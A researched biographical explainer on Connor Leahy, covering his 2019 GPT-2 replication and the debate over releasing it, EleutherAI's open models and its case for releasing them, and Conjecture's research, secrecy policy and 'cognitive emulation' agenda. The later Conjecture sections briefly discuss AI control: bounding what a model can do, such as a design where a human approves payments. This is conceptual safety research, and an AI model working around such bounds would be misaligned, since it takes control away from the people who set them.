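# Connor Leahy: from a GPT-2 replication to EleutherAI, Conjecture and ControlAI

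## Who is Connor Leahy, and what did his 2019 copy of GPT-2 achieve?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner. In 2019, as an undergraduate in Munich, he tried to copy GPT-2, a text-writing system whose full version the AI lab OpenAI was withholding. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built open language models, and from 2022 to 2026 he led Conjecture, a company working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Since March 2026 he has been US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

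A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. By repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text, it can write whole passages or answer a question. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and their count measures the model's size. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model, and nobody can withdraw them afterward. The 2019 dispute was about who should have one model's weights.

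### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model could stay coherent for a page or more. On familiar subjects it produced reasonable text about half the time, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

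OpenAI withheld the weights, training code and dataset, and published a much smaller model with 117 million parameters. It said it was worried that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam or abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI wanted to keep the first group of owners small and allow time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. That same month, the digital-rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting its claims.

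In May OpenAI turned the refusal into a "staged release", putting out larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each. A 345-million-parameter model went public, while selected partners got the 762-million and 1.5-billion versions. (OpenAI later gave the three smaller sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million. They are the same models.)

Leahy had already tried the small version of GPT-2. In a January 2024 TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, he recalled running it on his laptop with four friends at a hackathon at the Technical University of Munich. It could barely string sentences together, but he saw in it "a spark of generality", a first hint of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks. He said he dropped his plans for an ordinary career.

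Leahy was recalling this five years later, when he was running an alignment company. His motives as reported in 2019 were less solemn. *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, a Chinese tech article from the time by Wen Geng, drew three from Leahy's writing: he was angry that OpenAI had closed the model, he believed information should be free, and he thought copying the model would be very cool.

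### How he built the copy

Leahy had studied computer science at the university since 2017 and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He was also building a system at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry to recognise features in images of neurons. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical post of June 2019, he wrote that he had never before used a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) or the chips he trained the model on, and that he remembered nothing of TensorFlow, the Google software that ran them.

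The chips were TPUs, which Google designs for machine learning and lent to researchers for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud. Whenever Leahy ran short of computing power, he told the team there, and to his surprise they usually gave him more. He first tried to chain single TPUs together, as Google's documentation said he could. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he checked Google's code and found that nobody had written the feature. He then moved to "pods", clusters that Google had already wired up.

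He first trained two smaller models, both of which he published. One had 117 million parameters, and the other, which he named PrettyBig, was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter model. By his account, PrettyBig was for a while the largest GPT-2 model that anyone could download. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model then took about a week on a pod that Google could reclaim at any moment and occasionally did. He thought the pod was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

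The work took Leahy about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost 600 to 800 euros. In his own post, he wrote that he worked in the university's computer lab with an old ThinkPad and noise-cancelling headphones, while the training ran in Google's data centres. Later press accounts said he worked in a dormitory room.

The euro figure is often repeated, but it is misleading. It covers building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments, but not the hardware, which Google paid for. Leahy wrote in the notes to *GPT2*, his code repository, that the dataset alone cost about 500 euros. In *OpenGPT-2*, an account of a copy of the same size made at Brown University that summer, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cloud computing cost of one training run at about $50,000. That is probably closer to the market value of the computing Leahy received.

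OpenAI's paper left gaps, and Leahy filled them with guesses and substitutes:

- **The text.** He had to collect his own. He started from a public list of Reddit links, newer than OpenAI's, downloaded the pages and stripped out the text with one extraction tool where OpenAI had used two. He guessed that OpenAI had joined the documents end to end with a marker between them. He also added a twist of his own, so that 70 percent of the time the model saw only texts of at least 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
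- **The optimiser**, the rule that turns each error into a small change of the weights. OpenAI, he believed, had used Adam, which stores two running averages for every parameter. For this model that means some 3 billion extra numbers, and Leahy could not fit them into the chips' memory even at reduced precision. He took Adafactor, which keeps a compressed summary instead.
- **The settings.** He did not know how OpenAI had varied the size of the training steps over time, nor how it had used dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training so that it does not lean too heavily on any of them.

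He also saw little reason to set aside text for testing. This came back to bite him within days.

### How good was it?

The usual yardstick for a language model is perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Take a text of N tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

which is one divided by the (geometric) average of those probabilities. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing blindly among ten options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

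Leahy had announced a replication because he had used the same hardware, the same model size and code as close to the paper as he could make it. A week later, he retracted much of this in an *Addendum*. He had let training and test data mix, used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand, and shown sample texts from a version about halfway through training. OpenAI had since helped him measure the model properly. The table gives his corrected scores and the best earlier results that OpenAI listed for comparison with GPT-2.

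| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Copy divided by GPT-2 | Best before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 | 99 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 | 46.54 |

Leahy's copy was much weaker than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, it gave the right word an average probability of less than 1 percent, compared with nearly 12 percent for GPT-2. On all three tests, the copy also did worse than the earlier records that GPT-2 had broken. The comparison with those records is slightly unfair because some of the older models had trained on the same kind of text as the test, but GPT-2 broke them without such training.

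Leahy did not think his model's text generation was even as dangerous as that of the 117-million-parameter model OpenAI had released in February. His model matched GPT-2's size and nearly matched its design, but it did not perform as well. In the addendum, he said he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. But in the notes to his code, he wrote that he had not been able to reach the original's performance, did not know why, and could find no bug to explain it.

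Later accounts left out most of this. TRT World's *Why this top AI guru thinks we might be in extinction level trouble*, a television interview from his years at Conjecture, introduced Leahy as "lauded for his groundbreaking work in reverse-engineering" GPT-2. He did show that one self-taught student with borrowed chips could assemble and train a model of that size, which was not obvious in early 2019.

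### Why he planned to publish it, and why he did not

On 6 June 2019, before anyone knew how weak the copy was, Leahy published a long essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, alongside the technical post. In it, he said he would release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He asked for counterarguments and gave an address for them.

Leahy thought that society would have to deal with machine-written fakes sooner or later, and that a public model would make people start, while secrecy would only leave them afraid. He did not think automatic detectors would solve the problem, because people who rely on a detector have only moved their trust from their own judgement to a machine. His argument has some merit, but it is a better argument for releasing some model than for releasing this one, since anyone could already download OpenAI's 345-million-parameter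 version, or PrettyBig, and see what machine-written text looked like.

OpenAI got in touch almost at once. Leahy talked with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu for about an hour and came away with a better opinion of the company. They had debated the release among themselves far more than the announcement suggested. Clark also told him things he had not known about the model's possible dangers and about how governments and intelligence agencies work, but Leahy still meant to publish.

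Leahy changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. He explained his reasoning on 13 June in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, and little of it concerned GPT-2 itself. He argued that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need to develop a habit of caution before then. But publishing first helps researchers' careers and wins market share. If colleagues also mock anyone who waits, each lab will cut its safety checks to keep up with the others. So researchers should respect a colleague's decision to delay, even when the worry behind it turns out to be wrong. Publishing over OpenAI's objection, he thought, would have damaged that habit the first time it was seriously tested.

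Leahy still stood by most of his first essay, and perhaps most of the people who wrote to him had favoured release. His new argument holds whether or not OpenAI was right about GPT-2. That makes it hard to refute but also rather generous, because a company with a weak case, or a commercial reason for secrecy, can claim the same deference. He also had a narrower reason, which was that someone might use his weights as a "shortcut" and train a stronger model from them with less computing.

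Soon afterwards, readers of an online forum about reasoning and AI risk disagreed about why Leahy had decided not to release the model. One commenter thought his motive was status. In this commenter's view, Leahy had announced a historic act at great length, the model had turned out not to work, and refusing to release it on principle let him keep a place in the story. The commenter guessed that he would have released it out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same arguments as insults. A defender replied that an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI, about the most flattering thing he could have been offered, had not changed his plan to release the model, and that he had answered many hostile comments on their merits. The defender did concede that a model that doesn't work is less tempting to release than a successful one.

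Leahy replied in the comments under his essay that learning the copy was weak had removed most of his safety worries and made him inclined to dump it online and apologise. He called the decision not to release it "mostly symbolic", a signal of good faith for the day when somebody succeeded. This fits his published reasons, while the simple flattery story fits the OpenAI conversation badly. But he gave up little by withholding a weak model, so his decision is much weaker evidence of his motives than holding back a working GPT-2 would have been.

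Another forum reader objected that a cooperative person would have emailed OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. That may be true, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public.

### What became of the weights

For about two months, other groups showed the restraint that Leahy had hoped to encourage. In August 2019 OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases for their own models.

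Then the Brown group published a full-size copy, including the weights. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built it by adapting the code of Grover, the Washington team's model, and they too had free computing from Google. Its perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay only made sense if copying was difficult, and they had just shown that it was not. They added that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them made detection harder. They had written to GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions, without success, which lends some support to Leahy's noisier approach.

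OpenAI released its own 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019). Larger language models had come out since August, but OpenAI wanted to finish its staged release as a test case. It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model added little risk from more believable text. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. A few months without documented abuse is thin evidence about the original fear, though better than anyone had in February. The stakes shrank quickly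 in any case, and by June 2024 training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024).

OpenAI described the release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019, last revised 13 November). The report presents staged release as a way to allow time between models to weigh the risks and benefits as model sizes grew. It also covers OpenAI's research with outside partners.

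## What did he do at EleutherAI and Aleph Alpha?

A year after deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2, Leahy set out with others to build and publish a copy of its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights, so outsiders could use the model only by sending text to OpenAI's servers and getting text back.

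### A chat server with borrowed chips

On 3 July 2020, Leahy posted a link on the TPU Podcast's chat server to a new paper on training very large models and suggested they "give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days". Leo Gao, another member, replied "this but unironically". In its *FAQ*, EleutherAI dated its start to that exchange. Four days later the group had its own server on Discord, a chat service, at first under the name LibreAI. The name EleutherAI, which came later, is from the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI counts Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as its founders.

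Leahy brought the computing power, as he still had free access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 work. The others wanted to see how far they could get with it. EleutherAI (2021) recalled in its one-year retrospective, *What A Long, Strange Trip It's Been*, that they did not expect to get far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had almost no hierarchy. Each project had a leader and a few core contributors, and newcomers asked them for tasks. According to the FAQ, Leahy set the group's "alignment vision and general direction", Stella Biderman, a mathematician and AI researcher, coordinated the work, Gao led the dataset and Black led the model training. By late October 2020 the group had started training models with up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest it had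 finished had 1.3 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-2.

They also considered pooling volunteers' home computers but decided against it. They thought that training was too delicate for the methods then available, that they would never find enough contributors to outperform the chips they already had, and that a malicious participant could ruin the result. Instead, in January 2021, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, agreed to supply the processors for a model on GPT-3's scale without charge. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank the company prominently, to make a smaller version of the model that would be cheaper to run, and to publish the weights.

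A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware for months. When people asked for a date, Leahy would answer, "Every time you ask for ETA, it gets pushed back a week". He added that everyone had day jobs and was doing this in their spare time. His own job was at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, where he was a researcher by 21 January 2021, the date of an interview in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*. He left that October, according to Imagination in Action's speaker biography, *Connor Leahy*.

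### What the group built, and Leahy's share in it

| Release | Date | Size | Who led it | Leahy's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | End of 2020 | 825 GiB | Leo Gao | Last of twelve authors |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Sid Black | Fourth of five authors |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Ben Wang, with Aran Komatsuzaki | Not an author |
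| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | Sid Black and Stella Biderman | Worked on the alignment discussion with three others |

The Pile came first because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text. The Pile was more than twenty times the size of GPT-2's dataset and combined 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, books, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. *The Pile* (2021) tested the mixture by training three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 gigabytes of text from different collections. On Wikipedia articles, the model trained on the Pile had a perplexity of 5.59 (lower is better), compared with 8.27 for a model trained on filtered web text and 11.75 for one trained on raw web text. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the Pile includes Wikipedia. But the Pile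 model was also much better at predicting code and scientific papers, and it was about as good as the filtered-web model at guessing the last words of passages from novels.

EleutherAI's members trained the two GPT-Neo models as practice for something much larger, then left them on their hard drives for months. When they published the models, the interest surprised them. By July 2021, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face.

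GPT-J had even less to do with the founders' original plan. While the group waited for CoreWeave's machines, it had spare TPUs, and Wang used new, simpler code to train GPT-J on them. He reported that the model performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. The citation for GPT-J names only Wang and Komatsuzaki, though Leahy sometimes gets the credit, and the introduction to the interview transcripts calls him its creator.

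GPT-NeoX-20B was the closest EleutherAI came to GPT-3, with about a ninth of its parameters. EleutherAI trained it on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The members wanted to keep every intermediate copy of the model but had too little storage, so somebody had to move files by hand. EleutherAI later admitted that they forgot more than once, and the run crashed. They had also left the page that tracked the training open to the public to see who would notice. The first to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

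The model was good for its time. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with FairSeq, a public 13-billion-parameter model, on 32 tests. The model did better on 22, worse on four, and about the same on six. Adding five worked examples before each question raised its average score by about six percentage points, but FairSeq's by only two. The team suspected that the Pile was the reason for the larger gain. The model did far worse than FairSeq on one test, which involved choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, and the team could not explain why.

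Biderman later told a US Senate forum that three of the group's models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when released. This probably needs qualifying for GPT-J, because Black and colleagues also list PanGu-α, a 13-billion-parameter Chinese model from spring 2021, as freely available. The claim is stronger for GPT-NeoX-20B, though larger open models soon overtook it. By the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth place, and the largest open model matched GPT-3 in size.

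Leahy's recorded share of the technical work shrank as EleutherAI's models got larger. He started the group, got its first chips, set its direction and spoke for it in public, and it might not have existed without him. But Black, Gao, Biderman and Wang did more than he did to build what EleutherAI is known for.

### The case for releasing the models

Early in 2021 Leahy gave his reasons in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. He thought that convincing machine-made content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything. But he believed the group could let academics and others with little money study the technology, and do safety research of its own, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

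The group made the full argument later that year in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which Leahy afterwards defended as the group's official position. It first argues that researchers need a model's weights to find out what happens inside it, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had been in use for a while without catastrophe, so the group concluded that models of that size were evidently not a threat to the world. It thought this gave researchers a chance to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

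The group also argued that withholding would not work. It believed OpenAI did more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, because the paper showed that simply building a bigger model was enough. Any organisation with money could now do the same, and several already had. The group expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to do more than 99 percent of the harm, and assumed that nobody could keep the technology from them.

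Finally, EleutherAI argued that delay does not fix the underlying weakness, which is that people are easy to deceive. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned for making fake pictures easier to make. It also thought companies were getting easy credit for safety by putting their models behind a paid service, while troll farms and social media algorithms did more damage.

The research argument is the best of these, and other people's work soon supported it. The claim about dangerous actors is weaker. The two 99 percent figures are guesses, and EleutherAI's own history supports only part of the conclusion. The post reasoned that if random volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could. But the volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3, and they needed a sponsor's cluster to get as far as they did. A government or a large company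 could have built one without EleutherAI's help, but a small group of fraudsters probably could not, so free weights would make a real difference to them.

The post did say that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, if it somehow had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post did not say at what size between the two the group would stop releasing models.

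Much of this was already in Leahy's first GPT-2 essay in 2019, especially the point about deception. But EleutherAI's post left out his later argument for deferring to a colleague's caution even when it is mistaken. OpenAI was withholding GPT-3, and EleutherAI answered that models of this size were not very dangerous. By Leahy's 2019 reasoning, that was not enough to justify overriding OpenAI's caution. He could have argued that OpenAI had lost its claim to deference by selling access, and the post's complaint about paid services hints at this, but the post never makes the argument. He seems to have changed his position and left the change largely unexplained.

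### Did EleutherAI speed up the race?

Many people who work on alignment worry about anything that makes AI more capable sooner, since it leaves less time to make it safe, and some of them thought EleutherAI was doing this. Leahy once asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk, to support the group. A grant-maker there recalled turning him down because the project looked mostly like capabilities research, but telling him the fund would be interested in paying for alignment research.

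The Pile is better evidence for the charge than EleutherAI's models. The models trailed the best private ones by a wide margin, so a leading lab had little to learn from them, whereas a good dataset is useful to everyone. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile, as its developers confirmed to Black and colleagues. Jurassic-1 was larger than any model EleutherAI ever released.

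Leahy answered the charge in a long interview in 2022. He repeated that the GPT-3 paper had done nearly all the damage, and said critics were judging with hindsight. He said that at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, "everyone knew about this, except the alignment community". He pointed to researchers who had used GPT-J to find and edit facts stored in a model, and to the alignment group Redwood Research, which had worked with GPT-Neo. He thought EleutherAI had also made alignment respectable among ordinary machine-learning researchers. Of five core members who changed jobs because of the group, four went into alignment.

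He also denied that EleutherAI released everything it found. By his account, it discovered at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else and kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which the group later published. His account is the only evidence for the timing. His view of the releases was less certain than the one in the 2021 post. He said that publishing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", though he did not think it was one.

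The interviewer later tried to estimate EleutherAI's net effect, counting the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as one unit. His total ranged from one unit of harm to more than three units of benefit. He counted the Pile as slightly harmful and the members' move into alignment as a clear gain, and conceded that the way he added the ranges was statistically invalid, though it would be hard to produce a much better estimate. Another researcher estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier, but Meta would have finished its 175-billion-parameter model only two weeks earlier. If that is roughly right, openness helps small groups much more than large ones, and EleutherAI's releases probably did little to speed up the leading labs.

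The same evidence also makes the benefit look smaller. Larger open models arrived within months of GPT-NeoX-20B, so even without EleutherAI, safety researchers would not have waited very long for a model to study. EleutherAI probably gave them a head start of a year or so, when few others were willing to do that.

### Leaving

By early 2022 Leahy was finding it hard to run EleutherAI with volunteers. Members were happy to try new ideas but often didn't fix bugs or collect data, and they had less free time after the pandemic. He compared running the group to herding very clever cats. In March he and Black launched Conjecture, which paid its staff and kept its research private by default. Gao and Wang went to OpenAI, and the people who remained spent most of their time on projects run by other organisations. For several months they wondered if EleutherAI was finished.

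Biderman came to share Leahy's view of volunteer work, with the added reason that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. Unlike Leahy, she wanted to keep the work open, and she spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit institute, which was incorporated in early 2023. Its backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, according to TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*.

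Leahy and Black formally stepped down as leaders in the same announcement, and Leahy wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to friends he trusted. He kept a seat on the board. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took over, with more than twenty regular contributors now working full-time. Since others were now publishing large models, EleutherAI planned to spend more time on the research it had wanted those models for, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

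## What did Conjecture set out to do, and why did it end?

Leahy and Sid Black tried to make Conjecture the full-time laboratory that EleutherAI's volunteers could not sustain. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Conjecture started in London in March 2022 with the three founders and five employees, most of them former EleutherAI members or independent researchers.

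### Why a company

Conjecture's founders chose to build a company that would sell products, though many alignment groups live on donations. In its April announcement, Conjecture (2022) explained that such a company could raise money quickly and offer researchers years of security, and that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission. The founders also kept complete control. They had no product yet, but in a note to *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they mentioned a paid service built on useful models, interpretability tools, "or something else entirely". They did not intend to make the most powerful AI more powerful, and did not think they had to do so to make a profit.

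Their backers included Nat Friedman, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the investor Daniel Gross, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the Tezos co-founder Arthur Breitman and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The announcement did not include the amount raised. Two anonymous critics later put it at roughly $10 million for 2022, and Conjecture neither confirmed nor corrected the figure when it replied to them. The critics also counted at least 22 staff at the company in mid-2023.

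The founders expected AGI soon, and thought it would probably come from scaling up existing machine-learning methods. They were open about how worried they were. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists a post by Maris Sala reporting a survey of the company's staff on when AGI would arrive and how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction.

### What the researchers tried

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it hard to say what the neuron represents. Black, Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture suspected that the neuron was the wrong unit to study.

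Their alternative starts from a property of networks whose neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Take a tiny network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, one neuron is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2x − 1. So the network follows one of three straight-line rules, depending on which neurons are on. With thousands of inputs, these ranges become polytopes, many-dimensional shapes with flat sides, and the network follows one linear rule inside each.

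The team found that polytopes were less polysemantic than neurons. But in a November review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) said the result had negligible practical use, because it was unclear how polytopes could help anyone interpret a network better. The founders also thought they had spent too long polishing it.

Sharkey was the lead author of another 2022 project, on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes a list of neuron activities, x, and rewrites it as a longer list of "features", f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the original activities from the features as x̂. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

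‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second when many features are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope each feature will represent one thing a person can name, even where each neuron represents several. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher recalled helping "start the SAE boom" there. That is a participant's own estimate, but the SAE research was probably the company's most influential technical work. The November review did not mention it, and said only that several interesting results were coming.

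Conjecture's most popular early post, by two people writing together as janus, proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator. If a model writes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, it doesn't have either character's goals. It produces both characters, which janus called simulacra, and could as easily produce others. This is a useful correction for anyone who imagines a chatbot as a single person with fixed aims. The founders later reported that the post helped newcomers more than experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about such models. The critics also objected to the post's more speculative parts, such as the suggestion that a large enough model playing a superintelligent character would itself be superintelligent. They found no rigorous argument or experiment to support it. Both writers left Conjecture in late 2022.

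Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce independent researchers with alignment ideas unlike anyone else's. Most of the five participants said its main benefit was a better understanding of the field and of why alignment is hard. The founders said it did not produce the radically different research programmes they had wanted, and they did not plan a second round.

### The infohazard policy

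An infohazard is knowledge that could do harm if it spread, and for an alignment company the obvious example is a discovery that would make AI more capable. From the start, Conjecture kept its work private by default and reviewed it before publishing. In July 2022 Leahy published the internal rules, which bound every employee. Conjecture split its projects into silos, so staff might not know the details of a colleague's work, or even that it existed. Leahy, as "appointed infohazard coordinator", had access to everything.

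The policy was a sharp change for a founder of EleutherAI, but it fits his 2019 argument that researchers should practise caution before they need it. Conjecture's founders hoped that other organisations would copy it. By November 2022 many had praised the policy, but none had publicly adopted a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

The policy's weakness was that it depended on Leahy. Critics pointed out that only he could see the whole company, which made it hard for employees to judge its strategy or notice if it was adding to the danger. As far as the critics knew, he or a majority of the owners could also overturn the rules.

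### The founders' verdict

In its eight-month review (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), Conjecture concluded that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Its research had produced no new way to make networks easier to interpret, and its work on coordination had not slowed AI development. The founders counted good infrastructure and support for two training programmes in London as successes, but only as means to an end. Ben Pace, commenting on the Alignment Forum, liked that the company distinguished between shipping things it was pleased with and making progress on alignment.

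The verdict is harsher on the research than it needed to be, because eight months is a short time to solve a problem nobody had solved. The passages on money are more worrying. The founders had spent months seeking money from the usual funders of alignment research and had shaped their work to make sense to them, which slowed it down. They concluded that these funders could not pay for their plans and that they should have gone to venture capitalists and built products sooner. FTX had collapsed less than two weeks earlier, and the field had lost one of its largest sources of money.

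So the company set up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs, promised to publish rougher work faster, and decided to focus on one research agenda. The founders had also begun to take coordination between laboratories seriously, after first dismissing it as hopeless.

### Cognitive emulation

Leahy and Alfour announced the new agenda on 25 February 2023. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set the goal of "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, Leahy (2024) distinguished alignment, which means building an AI that wants what you want, from control, which means building one that does exactly what you tell it and whose abilities and limits you know in advance. He wrote that nobody knew how to achieve alignment, and he considered control a smaller and much easier part of the same problem.

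Conjecture's method was to break a mental task into simple steps of the kind a person would take. The company would fine-tune language models for individual steps and connect them with ordinary software. Engineers could check each step, then combine the steps into larger tasks. A page on the company's site, also called *Cognitive Emulation*, contrasted this with the usual approach, in which a developer trains one model to be as general and powerful as possible, then adds agents to make it more powerful and opens it to an unbounded environment. The page called such end-to-end systems "Magical".

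A firm that wants to process invoices could give a general AI agent access to its email and bank account and tell it to pay the bills. Or it could use one model to read the amount and the supplier, ordinary code to compare them with an order, and a person to approve the payment. In the second design, the model has no way to send money, so an engineer can rule that out beforehand without having to trust the model's intentions.

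Reliability is harder to achieve. Leahy wrote that the building blocks would work "with perfect accuracy", and that a CoEm system which could do a task once could repeat it indefinitely without error, but his post contained no test results. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and a chain of 100 only about 37 percent. Long chains therefore need nearly perfect parts, which language models are not.

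Conjecture withheld most technical details because it thought other developers were racing to build powerful systems. The missing details made the proposal hard to assess. Readers asked for a concrete research path and for the assumptions behind the strategy, and by June the company had not answered them. In the LessWrong comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader sharply lowered their estimate of Conjecture's future value. They argued that a small group is useful when others can build on its work, as they could with the interpretability and simulator research, but that CoEm would matter only if Conjecture succeeded on an extraordinary scale. Another reader replied that since nobody knows how to do alignment, a proposal that is really different and not obviously bad deserves credit.

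Both are reasonable, but the first applied more directly to Conjecture's position. Its team of about twenty was trying to replace the method that the largest AI companies were spending billions on. Many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change of direction.

Leahy had also lost faith in interpretability research. In a talk at MIT, he argued that there were barriers to it making AGI safer, and that by default it would probably do net harm. The general worry is that learning how a model works can help its developers make it more capable as well as safer. If so, EleutherAI's research argument for releasing models is much weaker.

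### The 2023 critique

In June 2023 the two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They recommended working at most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture, and advised funders not to give the company more money until it had addressed their concerns. Conjecture called the document "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line.

The critics thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a full conference paper. They complained of cherry-picked evidence and unclear hypotheses. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so, but objected that the critics were attacking old strategies and had not engaged with its current one, CoEm. The critics replied, fairly, that Conjecture had published too little about CoEm for anyone to do so.

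One commenter defended Conjecture by saying it was making long-shot bets, most of which are expected to fail. Another asked how funders should choose between teams making such bets if not by their results. That is a good question, though it was early to ask it after fifteen months. The defender also thought the advice against working there was overconfident, but dropped most of this objection in the exchange that followed.

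The charges against Leahy himself were more serious and less well supported. The critics wrote that he told people whatever they would find most compelling. One experienced researcher remembered him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing in the field when it dealt with governments. They gave no details because their sources wanted confidentiality, and Conjecture replied that it could not respond to private conversations with the details obscured. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but Conjecture's founding announcement counts in Leahy's favour on the charge about investors, because in it the company told everyone, investors included, that its primary goal was alignment research.

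The critics also cited Leahy's overstated GPT-2 replication and his changes of mind about releasing models. They reported that he put his full-size GPT-2 copy online on 13 November 2019, about a week after OpenAI released the original. That is poor evidence of inconsistency, because by then he was no longer overriding anyone's caution. His move from EleutherAI's openness to Conjecture's secrecy is better evidence. Conjecture complained that the critics had presented mistakes he had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity, and the critics then rewrote parts of their section about him to make his admission clearer.

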